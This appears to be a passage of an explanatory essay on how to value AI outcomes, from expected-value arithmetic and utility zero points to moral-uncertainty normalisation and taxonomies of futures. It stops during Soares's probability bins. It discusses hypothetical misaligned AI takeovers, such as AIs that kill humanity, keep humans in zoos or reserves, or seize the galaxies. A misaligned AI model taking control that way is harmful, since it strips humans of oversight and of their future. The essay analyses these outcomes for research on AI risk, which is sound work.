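# How to value the outcomes of advanced AI, from the worst futures to the best

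## What it means to score an unfriendly AI at zero

A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best human minds at almost every intellectual task. People who think about the results of building one have often sorted them into two classes. Either the AI pursues what humans would want on reflection, and the future goes extremely well, or it pursues something else, takes control and leaves nothing of worth. Early writers called the two kinds of AI friendly and unfriendly. The usual terms today are aligned and misaligned, depending on whether the AI's goals match what its makers, or humanity on reflection, would want. The common scoring gives the good class all the value and the bad class zero.

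Analysts score an unfriendly AI at zero because it simplifies hard comparisons. Whether this does any harm depends on what the zero stands for and what decision is being made.

### The arithmetic of two outcomes

The standard way to compare risky choices is by expected value. The analyst gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. For a decision to build superintelligence, with only two outcomes, the sum is

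value of building = (1 − p)G + pM

Here p is the probability of an AI takeover if somebody builds superintelligence. A takeover means that misaligned AI gains lasting control of the future, whether or not any humans survive. G is the expected value of the future if the AI is aligned, and M is the expected value after a takeover. Building superintelligence is the better choice only when the sum exceeds S, the expected value if nobody builds it.

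Suppose that the probability of a misaligned AI, p, is 0.2, the value of a good outcome, G, is 100, and the value of a misaligned one, M, is 0. Building is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Because M is zero, the second term drops out, and the analyst doesn't have to describe what a misaligned AI would do with the world. To compare two ways of building the same AI, the analyst doesn't have to estimate G either, because G multiplies both sides and the safer plan scores higher whether G is 100 or ten billion.

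G and M are both averages over many possible futures. G covers the human-controlled futures that aligned AI leads to, in which humans, or AIs acting for them, keep the deciding power. Humans can use that power badly, so some of these futures could be grim, while others would be near-best, meaning that they achieve most of the feasible value. M covers whatever misaligned AIs might do, from killing everyone to keeping a human population as a curiosity.

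The numbers in the formula are utilities, which, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit. If S is 60 in the example, building wins by 80 to 60. Adding 50 to every outcome makes G 150, M 50 and S 110. Building is then worth 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130, which still beats S by 20 points. Doubling all the numbers would also leave the ranking unchanged. Changes like these preserve the ratios of differences between outcomes, so S remains 60% of the way from M to G.

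On its own, "M = 0" cannot be wrong, because it only chooses where to put zero on the scale, as Celsius does with the freezing point of water. It becomes a claim about the world once the analyst has set zero at some other outcome, most often a universe with no minds in it. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) equates the value of humanity's future with the amount of value that an immediate, painless extinction would destroy. That amount is a difference between the values of two outcomes, so it doesn't depend on where zero is set.

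### Where the two classes came from

The older vocabulary goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. Yudkowsky did not score failure at zero, because he thought the bad consequences of failure, like the good consequences of success, could be of any size. He described one future much worse than an empty one, in which the rulers of a sealed-off digital society create and torture trillions of minds behind unbreakable defences.

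Yudkowsky used something close to the two-class arithmetic in his chapter on policy, where he placed most forms of unfriendly AI among the disasters that end intelligent life from Earth. He also warned that people who find every such risk equally unacceptable may choose badly. They may prefer a 95% chance of running a 90% risk to running a 20% risk for certain, because the first option comes with a supposed 5% chance of no risk. That gamble carries a total risk of 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, more than four times the alternative. The comparison needs only probabilities because every catastrophe counts as the same loss.

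Yudkowsky took the category of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe now commonly means an event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. The category therefore includes both extinction and severely disappointing futures. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence under sudden extinction, giving the example of an AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve a mathematical problem. He listed it again under futures in which an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. He also listed a takeover of the world by an upload, a human mind copied into a computer.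 In the worst case, he wrote, a world built on one egoistical upload's preferences would be "worse than worthless". The category therefore included outcomes better than, equal to and worse than an empty universe from the beginning.

It was reasonable to ignore these differences because the good outcome was so large. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, could support. With 10¹³ stars and ten billion biological humans around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, so each second of delay in settling it loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay humans could realistically cause would last years or decades. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage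 point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

A simple model gives a figure of that order. If value accrues evenly over a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, and so does an extra percentage point of risk if failure loses everything. If a tenth of the value survives failure, the percentage point is worth nine million years of delay instead of ten. Safety still matters far more than speed, so scoring failure at zero doesn't change the answer to the question Bostrom was asking.

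Bostrom's argument assumes an impartial view, which counts all welfare equally, including that of beings who may never exist. A person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Bostrom accepted that speed competes with safety on this second view, because people alive today may die before the benefits arrive.

For impartial purposes, the calculation reduces to Maxipok, a rule Bostrom proposed in 2002, which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he restated it as "a rule of thumb", since there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He also wrote that some extinctions might be relatively benign according to some theories of value, and that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition,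 be bad all things considered. Maxipok can therefore work without scoring catastrophes at zero, provided that the differences in value among OK outcomes, and among catastrophes, are small compared with the gap between the two classes. Bostrom acknowledged this condition in a remark quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of the rule. He said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

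The picture remains common. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that many people who expect superintelligence see outcomes as "effectively all-or-nothing". They think that failing to align AI would disempower humanity for good, while success would give humanity a tool that will solve its other problems. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* reports that many longtermists, people who give great weight to effects on the far future, treat improving that future as the same task as reducing existential risk. Forethought disputes both positions, so these are an opponent's descriptions, but the all-or-nothing view does match the formula with M at zero. Most of the 2025 paper's objections concern G. For example, a small group of people could use an aligned AI to seize power, and might do so before there is a superintelligence that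 could help prevent it.

### Three claims inside one number

With the zero fixed at an empty universe, the score "unfriendly means zero" packs together three claims about misaligned AI.

- **Sameness:** all the futures that misaligned AIs might produce are about equally good.
- **Emptiness:** these futures are, on average, about as good as an empty universe.
- **Negligibility:** whatever value they hold is tiny beside the value of a good outcome.

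If every misaligned future were worth exactly as much as an empty universe, sameness and negligibility would both follow. But few people mean exactly zero, and if they mean "about zero", one claim can hold without the other. To see how, suppose we count value in good lives, with a life of agony as minus one, and a good outcome holds 10²³ lives, Bostrom's figure for biological humans in the supercluster. Ten billion lives, somewhat more than the Earth's present population, is one part in ten trillion of that, so we can treat any smaller total as equivalent to an empty universe.

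Sameness can fail even when emptiness and negligibility hold. Imagine two misaligned AIs that are equally likely to take over, one of which would maintain 10¹⁵ contented minds and the other 10¹⁵ minds in agony. The average is zero, as emptiness requires, and each future is only a hundred-millionth the size of a good outcome, so it is negligible. Yet anyone who can influence which AI takes over has 2 × 10¹⁵ lives at stake. *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect such a spread. The worst designs may lie close to the friendly ones, because an almost friendly AI still deals with humans, whereas most AIs built with no attempt at friendliness would not treat humans in any special way. Later writers use the term "near miss" for an almost-aligned AI whose error makes the outcome worse than if nobody had tried to align it.

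The assumption that a takeover leaves the universe empty can fail even when the other assumptions hold. Suppose every takeover ends with 10¹⁵ contented minds. The outcomes are all alike, and each is still worth only a hundred-millionth of G. But 10¹⁵ good lives is a hundred thousand times the cut-off for an empty universe, so someone comparing a takeover with a pandemic that leaves no survivors should not give the two the same score. Greaves allows for even better outcomes. She notes that even if an AI with no feelings of its own replaced humanity, the result need not be an existential catastrophe, provided that the AI went on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. The LessWrong draft offers evolution as a precedent, since evolution is not at all friendly, yet people place a low but positive value on the nature it produced. The precedent is weak because those people are themselves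 products of evolution and may be inclined to like its results.

Negligibility looks the safest of the three when G is astronomically large, but it is the only one that fails when G is small. Suppose every takeover leaves a reserve with two billion good lives, which falls below the cut-off and so counts as empty. Suppose also that humans would never have settled space and the aligned future would have held ten billion good lives. M is then a fifth of G. Anyone who doubts that humans will settle space, or who denies that value keeps growing in proportion to population, may be close to this position. For those who expect a vast future, the main support for negligibility is value fragility, the claim that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would produce a future with almost no value.

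Even if M is negligible compared with G, dropping it from the formula may not be justified, because the formula weights each value by its probability. Suppose M is 1, G is 100, and the probability of takeover, p, is 0.99. The aligned future then contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the value of building, and takeover contributes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, about half of the total. The people most pessimistic about alignment therefore have the most reason to estimate M carefully, though they are often the most willing to treat it as zero.

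How much this matters depends on the decision being made. A government deciding whether to allow superintelligence now, later or never has to place M on the same scale as S and G. A funder dividing money between preventing takeover and preventing pandemics that could kill everyone needs to know whether takeover is as bad as extinction. A developer that doubts it can fully align its AI may need to know how much misaligned futures differ in value, to decide whether to work on making failure milder. It may also need to know whether a partial attempt at alignment would add to s-risk, the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth. The choice between making catastrophe less likely and improving the futures that avoid it depends on G at least as much as on M.

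## Choosing whose values count and where the scale begins and ends

To say how far M lies below G, we first have to decide what the numbers measure, which outcome is set to zero, and whose values the scale reflects.

### How gambles give outcomes their numbers

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to derive utilities from a ranking of gambles. The ranking has to meet four conditions. It must cover every pair of gambles (completeness). If X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X must rank above Z (transitivity), and some mixture of X and Z must be exactly as good as Y (continuity). Mixing the same third outcome into two gambles in the same proportion must not change which is better (independence). For any ranking that meets all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value puts the gambles in the same order.

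*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses this method to score futures. It assigns 0 to human extinction with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It scores every other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two. For example, a future in which civilisation carries on much as it is today has a utility of 0.6 if an evaluator thinks it is exactly as good as a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction.

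Shifting or stretching the whole scale changes no decision, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot anything is. Squaring the numbers would keep the outcomes in the same order but would change some decisions. The present would drop from 0.6 to 0.36, so a coin toss between the best future and extinction would now rank above the present.

Some moral views don't fit this framework because they hold that certain outcomes can't be compared. Moorhouse and MacAskill set those views aside, which is necessary to get a single number for M. A view doesn't have to be consequentialist to fit, since someone can rank outcomes without being committed to always bringing about the best one.

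### Which outcome gets the zero

The zero does matter in models that multiply the chance of survival by the value of the future that follows, as Moorhouse and MacAskill's does. Suppose extinction is worth 0, survival is worth 50, and the chance of survival is 0.8. One project would raise the chance of survival to 0.9, and another would raise the value of survival to 55. The first project gives 0.9 × 50 = 45 and the second gives 0.8 × 55 = 44, so the first is better.

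If the zero moves up by 20 points, to the value of the present continuing, survival is worth 30, or 35 with the quality project. The products are then 0.9 × 30 = 27 for the survival project and 0.8 × 35 = 28 for the quality project, so the ranking flips although nothing in the world has changed. This happens because the multiplication leaves out extinction, which is now worth −20. Including it gives 27 − 2 = 25 and 28 − 4 = 24, so the survival project wins by one point, as before. A model that only multiplies the probability of survival by its value therefore has to set zero at the value of whatever happens when survival fails.

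People use at least three different zeros, and they are easy to confuse.

- **An empty universe.** A positive number then means that an outcome is better than nothing at all, and a negative number that it is worse. This is the most useful zero for asking whether a takeover would be good or bad in itself.
- **Human extinction, with whatever follows it.** This is not a single outcome, because what follows depends on what killed everyone. A pandemic would leave the other animals and an unused galaxy.
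- **The present continuing.** This suits a decision about whether to act, because the numbers become gains and losses. But "the present" might mean today's conditions lasting forever, or it might mean the best current forecast, which already includes some chance of takeover.

Extinction by AI differs from an empty universe because the AI still exists. It may have experiences of its own, or create other beings that do, and it may use matter and energy that some other civilisation would have used. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this by including "no morally valuable successor" in their definition of extinction. If an AI killed every human and then filled the galaxy with flourishing minds, that future would not be at 0 on their scale. An analyst who uses the scale and assigns 0 to every AI takeover is adding an assumption that Moorhouse and MacAskill did not make.

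### When a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe

Greaves reaches a similar point by trying to define existential catastrophe. Defining it as the extinction of the human species has two problems. Humans will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the worry can only be premature extinction. The loss of one species also need not be a disaster if its successors are intelligent and sentient too. Her improved definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, but this leaves out futures such as a permanent global dictatorship in which people survive in misery.

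So she turns to lost value. An event C is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future:

E(now) − E(given C) > α × [E(now) − E(given X)]

X is immediate, painless extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future is worth 80 in expectation today, 20 after a takeover and 0 after extinction. The takeover destroys 60 of the 80 points, or 75%, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%.

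Greaves defines catastrophe in terms of expected value because judging by hindsight, or by the best future still possible, would give odd answers in some cases. In one case, a dictatorship takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humans die out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. Expected value has collapsed, but under a definition based on the best that humanity could still achieve, the takeover would not be a catastrophe, because the best possible future is still possible. In another case, powerful AI has secretly made the dictatorship permanent, and people later find out. Anyone who simply updates on this discovery will see expected value fall. Greaves would rather not count the discovery as a second catastrophe, so she prefers a calculation based on what an event would bring about instead of what it is evidence for.

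The definition also has a positive counterpart, the existential eucatastrophe, which is an event that raises expected value by as much as the future was already worth. Aligned superintelligence might qualify, depending on how likely people already thought it was. If G is worth 100, extinction and M are worth 0, and takeover has a 50% chance, the future is worth 50 today and success would add another 50, which is enough to qualify. If takeover had only a 1% chance, the future would already be worth 99 and success would add only 1.

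All of this assumes that premature extinction would be an enormous loss. For someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction, the right-hand side of the formula is negative, and even an event that changed nothing would count as a catastrophe. Greaves accepts that such people need a different benchmark. Some give suffering far more weight than happiness, and others think that the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives.

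### Whose ranking it is

Suppose an AI painlessly kills everyone alive and then creates 10¹⁵ contented minds. On the impartial view, the welfare of the new minds far outweighs the loss to the people killed. A person-affecting evaluator who counts only existing people sees about eight billion early deaths and no benefit to offset them. An empty universe is an awkward zero for that evaluator, who is asking what happens to a fixed population. The more natural zero is everyone dying now, with other outcomes scored by how much life they add, as in Bostrom's model of life expectancy. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction is on person-affecting views, since most of the usual case for its badness concerns people who would never be born.

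Writers on AI risk often ask what humanity would want on reflection, instead of using either standard. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition. It is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. His proposal starts by giving all living humans equal weight, though their extrapolated wishes might favour a different weighting.

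Supporters of this standard think that humans, on reflection, would value digital people and very strange aliens for their own sake, including aliens who felt nothing for humans in return. The standard can still rank futures differently from a sum of welfare. A galaxy of identical machines in permanent bliss might hold the largest possible amount of happiness, yet humans might conclude that it lacked friendship, variety and achievement, and score it near the bottom. Nobody has worked out what humans would value on reflection, so anyone who uses this standard is guessing where their own values would end up, and that other people's would end up in the same place. If people's values would differ even after reflection, the value of a future depends on whose values are used.

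### How quickly value grows with resources

Evaluators who agree about what is good can still disagree about how much better it is to have more of it. On a linear view, twice as many galaxies used equally well are worth twice as much. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view a flawless civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the feasible value. They also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free and at peace, living in the solar system. A linear evaluator would give up that utopia for a gamble that had a 0.001% chance of producing a near-best future and would otherwise end in extinction.

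Bounded utility avoids this by capping value. A simple example is the function x/(x + 1), where x is the number of star systems that people are using well. One system is worth 0.5, nine are worth 0.9 and ninety-nine are worth 0.99, so everything from nine systems to the whole reachable universe falls in the top tenth of the scale.

A bounded scale changes decisions about AI. Suppose that an aligned superintelligence would settle the reachable universe (G), that humans without one would stay in the solar system (S), and that a takeover would kill everyone and leave nothing of value (M). On the linear view, S is negligible compared with G, so building the superintelligence is worth the risk unless takeover is nearly certain. On the bounded view, G is about 1 and S is 0.5, so building it is worth the risk only if the chance of takeover is below a half. If the takeover instead left humans nine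 star systems, M would be 0.9 on the bounded view, and the claim that M is negligible compared with G would be false.

Other views have diminishing returns but no ceiling. For example, each tenfold increase in resources might add the same amount of value. If each galaxy has a hundred billion stars, going from one star to the reachable universe takes about twenty-one tenfold increases, and going from one star to the whole Milky Way takes eleven. A civilisation that used the whole galaxy but never left it would then be a little over halfway up the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill find unbounded views like this less plausible than bounded ones.

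They also doubt that a ceiling compresses the scale as much as it appears to. The most natural ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a great many other civilisations. Suppose one unit is everything humanity could ever achieve, and the rest of the universe already supplies 1,000 units. The second half of humanity's contribution is then worth 99.9% as much as the first half, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In practice, then, this view also treats value as linear in what humanity achieves.

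The ceiling substantially compresses the scale only if it applies just to the difference that humanity makes. Such views have a technical flaw, because they can reject an option that gives the world at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness. They also need a rule for combining goods and bads. If the curve applies to goods and bads separately, a civilisation that filled the reachable universe with happy lives but let one star system's worth of misery persist would score about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the curve applies to goods minus bads, the same civilisation scores almost 1, but a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery cancel out, and adding one happy star system lifts the total from 0 to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that plausible views on which it is easy to get most of the available value are rare. Their conclusion depends on finding these oddities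 worse than trading a solar-system utopia for a 0.001% chance of something better, and many people will not.

Many people who accept an upper limit on how good the future can be see no lower limit on how bad it can be, since a horrible future can always get bigger. With G capped at 1 and no lower limit on M, a small chance of a very bad takeover can outweigh everything else in the formula.

### When two views disagree

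Someone torn between moral views might average the values those views assign, weighting each view by how credible it seems. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. For example, they might give two views 50% credence each. On view A, aligned futures are worth 1 and the futures that misaligned AIs would produce ("AI futures") are worth 0. On view B, AI futures are worth ten times as much as aligned ones. On both views, an empty universe is worth 0.

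| Scale | Future | View A | View B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned future fixed at 1 in each view | Aligned | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | AI | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Better future fixed at 1 in each view | Aligned | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| | AI | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Fixing the aligned future at 1 makes AI futures five times better on average than aligned ones, while fixing the better future at 1 makes aligned futures slightly better. Each view ranks the futures as before, and view B still has its ratio of ten to one. Only the size of view B's unit relative to view A's has changed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method does not determine that relative size, because it builds each scale from a single ranking.

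The size of the unit can change which future ranks higher. If view B gives aligned futures a value of k and AI futures 10k, AI futures are better by 9k on view B, while aligned futures are better by 1 on view A. With equal credence in the two views, AI futures have the higher expected value whenever k is more than 1/9. A tie takes a 10% credence in view B if aligned futures are fixed at 1 on both views, and about 53% if the better future is fixed at 1 on each. An analyst who can't defend a particular k can at least report the value at which the ranking changes.

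An essay on the website Reducing Suffering illustrates the same puzzle with two elephants and a human who are all about to feel pain. Each elephant counts either as much as the human or, based on an outdated neuron count, a quarter as much. If we measure in human units, helping both elephants is worth 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so it beats helping the human, which is worth 1. If we measure in units of the two elephants, helping the human is worth 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so it beats helping the elephants.

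The essay separates this from uncertainty about facts, which causes no such trouble. Suppose an evaluator is sure that only the amount of happiness matters but doesn't know whether the AIs would be conscious, and gives a 50% chance that their future would contain no happiness and a 50% chance that it would contain ten times as much as the aligned one. The average, five times the value of the aligned future, is then correct, and shrinking the unit in one of the two cases would be a mistake. So it matters a lot whether the 50% reflects doubt about facts or about values. Doubt over whether machines can feel is at least partly factual, while doubt over whether a machine's happiness counts as much as a person's is moral.

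One response to moral doubt is to choose the common unit by a rule. The zero-one rule gives every view's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. The Reducing Suffering essay objects that this probably favours selfishness, because it is much easier to get one person most of the way to their own best outcome than to do the same for all the animals on Earth. Moorhouse and MacAskill add an objection from cosmology. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under a rule that fixes the best feasible future at 1, this discovery should have cut the weight of unbounded views by the same factor in any choice with stakes of known size, which seems absurd.

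Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue instead for giving each view's scores the same variance, as the best way to give every view equal influence. With only the two futures in the example, this makes the gap the same size on both views, and at 50% credence the result is a tie. Adding an empty universe to the list, with equal weight on all three outcomes, makes the gap 2.12 on view A and 2.00 on view B, so aligned futures win. The addition changes the result even though nobody prefers the empty universe to an aligned future. One fix is to measure the spread only across options that no alternative beats on every view.

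Another approach is to set the unit by something the views agree on. If human lives have the same value on views A and B, and the views differ only about machine minds, then aligned futures should be worth 1 on both, and AI futures are worth more by 5 to 1. A defender of view A can reply that the agreement is only apparent, because view B may rank machines higher by giving human lives less value.

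Moorhouse and MacAskill tested several of these rules on a choice between two prospects. Their cautious option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Their ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. They gave equal credence to an unbounded view, a fully bounded one, and one with a ceiling but no floor. Fixing extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 gives the cautious option an average of about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, nearly all of it from the view with a ceiling but no floor. Equalising variance puts the cautious option slightly ahead, while the method based on points of agreement puts the ambitious option far ahead. They draw no firm conclusion about which rule is right, though they think the more plausible rules give unbounded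 views more influence over choices between outcomes better than extinction.

Another option, My Favourite Theory, avoids common units altogether by following whichever view has the most credence. But it ignores how much is at stake, and its result depends on how one counts views. If view A were split into two slightly different versions with 25% credence each, view B would win with any credence above 25%. The philosopher Gustafsson has shown that this method can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every view the person takes seriously. He finds the same fault in other methods that avoid comparing views directly, including variance normalisation.

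*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) treats each view as a negotiator and applies the mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution. For each option, the method takes each view's gain over what would happen without a deal, raises it to the power of that view's credence, and multiplies the results. It then selects the option with the largest product. Suppose views A and B have equal credence and can divide the reachable universe, with a share x going to aligned uses. View A scores this at x and view B at 10 − 9x. If failure to agree leaves each view with its own worst outcome, the gains are x and 9(1 − x), and the product is largest when x is a half. The method's main attraction is that multiplying all of view B's numbers by a thousand doesn't change this result.

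The method's weakness is that it depends on what would happen without a deal, which nothing determines because moral views don't literally negotiate. If the outcome would be an empty universe, the aligned share rises to 5/9. If it would be a fully aligned future, view A has nothing to gain from a deal and aligned uses get everything. If it would be an AI takeover, aligned uses get nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found two further problems. The method treats an even split as no better than tossing a coin for the whole prize, and it can give different answers depending on whether someone makes decisions separately or together. In their example, a person must choose between killing one and letting two die, and also between funding homeless people and reducing extinction risk. If the person makes the choices separately, the method settles each by a coin toss. If the person makes them together,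 it favours letting two die and funding extinction risk reduction, since each view then gets its preferred option on the question most important to it. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of averaging, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call this an open question.

Bargaining is most attractive when there is something to divide. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each moral view gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to their credence in it. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a donor torn between two causes, who might plausibly give 60% of her donations to global health. A government deciding whether to permit superintelligence can't divide the decision this way. If it considers that decision in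 isolation, and failure to agree means the worst outcome for each side, Nash's solution is a lottery weighted by credence. To do better, it would have to bargain over several decisions together, for example by letting one view determine whether to build superintelligence and another determine what happens to the galaxies afterwards.

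## Listing the possible outcomes

An analyst could keep dividing outcomes forever. She could separate the takeovers that kill everyone from those that leave survivors, then divide the second group by how many people survive and how well they live. At some point the extra detail stops affecting any decision, and she can use the expected-value formula to test where that point is.

### How finely to divide

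Suppose action a leads to outcome i with probability Pₐ(i), and outcome i has value v(i). A class C of outcomes, such as all AI takeovers, then contributes this much to the action's expected value:

Σ Pₐ(i) v(i) = Pₐ(C) × Vₐ(C)

Pₐ(C) is the total probability of the class. Vₐ(C) is the average value of its members, weighted by how likely each is, given that one of them occurs. The formula only rearranges terms, so it is always true, but the subscript "a" on V means that the average can differ from one action to the next. If no available action changes the members' relative odds, V is the same for every action, and the analyst can replace the class with its average value.

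The replacement goes wrong in the following case. An aligned future is worth 100 and the chance of takeover is 0.2. Half of takeovers kill everyone and are worth 0, and half leave people alive on a reserve and are worth 20, so the average value of a takeover, M, is 10. Building superintelligence is then worth 80 + 2 = 82. One project would cut the chance of takeover to 0.19 without changing M, which gives 81 + 1.9 = 82.9. Another would keep the chance of takeover at 0.2 but raise the share of takeovers that leave survivors from half to nine tenths. That raises M to 18 and the total to 80 + 3.6 = 83.6. The second project is better, but an analyst who keeps M fixed at 10 will score it at 82, the same as doing nothing.

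The mix can also change unintentionally. Suppose the deadly takeovers are sudden and the others gradual, and a security measure prevents half of the sudden ones and none of the gradual ones. The probability of a deadly takeover falls from 10% to 5%, and that of the others stays at 10%. The true value is 85 + 0.1 × 20 = 87, while keeping M at 10 gives 86.5. The error equals the probability of the class times the change in its average, here 0.15 × 3.33 = 0.5. If the values of the options differ by much more than this, the analyst can ignore the error.

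Shifts in probability within a class also don't matter if all its outcomes are equally good. An analyst can therefore build a usable class by grouping outcomes whose relative odds the decision-maker cannot change, or outcomes of about the same value. The first kind of class depends on who is deciding, since a company training an AI can affect things that a pandemic charity cannot, and the second depends on whose values are used to judge the outcomes. In both cases, the analyst must still estimate the average value of the class, which may require a much finer list of outcomes than the decision itself does.

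### Lists that sort by what happens

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk divides existential catastrophes into four kinds. Each is defined in relation to technological maturity, the stage at which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and doesn't recover. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irreversibly flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

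Bostrom's classes work well for listing ways to lose the future, as he intended, but less well for valuing what remains. Human extinction, for example, covers both a pandemic with no survivors and an AI that kills everyone. One of his examples of a flawed realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have replaced humans but have no experiences. An unconscious AI that wiped out humanity could therefore count as human extinction or as a flawed realisation, depending on whether one classifies the outcome by the deaths or by what followed them.

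The physicist Max Tegmark gives a more detailed list in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), with twelve scenarios that differ mainly in how humans and AIs get along.

- In "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights. In "egalitarian utopia", humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist by abolishing property and guaranteeing everyone an income.
- A "benevolent dictator" AI openly runs society by strict rules that most people welcome. A "protector god" looks after people while hiding well enough that many doubt it exists. A "gatekeeper" does as little as it can beyond preventing a rival superintelligence.
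- An "enslaved god" is a superintelligence that humans confine and use to produce technology and wealth, for good or ill.
- "Conquerors" get rid of humanity. "Descendants" also replace it, but gently, so that people come to see them as worthy children. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans, who feel like caged animals.
- In "1984", a surveillance state run by humans blocks superintelligence for good. In "reversion", people go back to a pre-industrial life. In "self-destruction", humanity kills itself some other way first.

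Most of these distinctions are useful to someone who counts only people alive today, since being conquered, being kept in a zoo and living under a well-meaning dictator are very different fates. Someone who takes the impartial view cares most about what the conquerors go on to do with billions of galaxies. The scenario doesn't specify this, so they might build a flourishing civilisation or create nothing that can feel.

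In *Five Worlds of AI*, Aaronson and Barak list only five outcomes: AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia and Paperclipalypse. They assign no probabilities, and they point out that humanity could move from one world to another over time. This is a problem for assigning values, because the same history could be counted twice. For example, a surveillance state in AI-Dystopia might later build a superintelligence that kills everyone, and that history would fall under both worlds. So each class has to describe whole histories, or at least the state in which they settle.

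At the other extreme, *60+ Possible Futures* lists one future in which every computer melts into green goo as a warning from aliens. No one can make that more or less likely, so an analyst can safely merge it with similar futures. The list also separates an unconscious AI that maximises some goal from a conscious one. In the unconscious case, the AI turns people into paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal, and neither it nor the paperclips can feel anything. This distinction may be worth keeping even if no one can influence which AI arrives, because the average value of a takeover could depend heavily on how likely each is.

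### Seven bins from Strong Utopia to Strong Dystopia

In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, instead sorted futures into bins by how good they are. Bensinger drew up most of the bins and Soares supplied the probabilities. The bins concern the part of the universe that humanity could reach before meeting the limits of physics or the defended borders of an alien civilisation.

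The last column below gives Soares's view of a hypothetical future in which humans never build superintelligence and nothing stronger ever overruns them. He gave odds of 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1, with almost no probability on the final bin. The percentages are these numbers divided by their total, 73.

| Bin | What it contains | Humans alone, never overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% |
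| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary humans, who lead fuller lives with far less pointless misfortune | 68% |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
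| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Under 0.5% |

Soares gave what he called rough, off-the-cuff probabilities for four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem involved in aiming a superintelligence at what they would ideally want. He treated Strong Utopia as practically certain in this scenario, which is close to true by definition.

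In the second scenario, humans deploy a superintelligence that isn't aligned with what they would ideally want. Soares gives Unconscious Meh about a 90% chance here, because he expects the AI's goals to have almost nothing in common with human ones. The scenario itself allows for a wide range of results, since an AI that took over and did something only slightly different from what humans wanted would also be misaligned.

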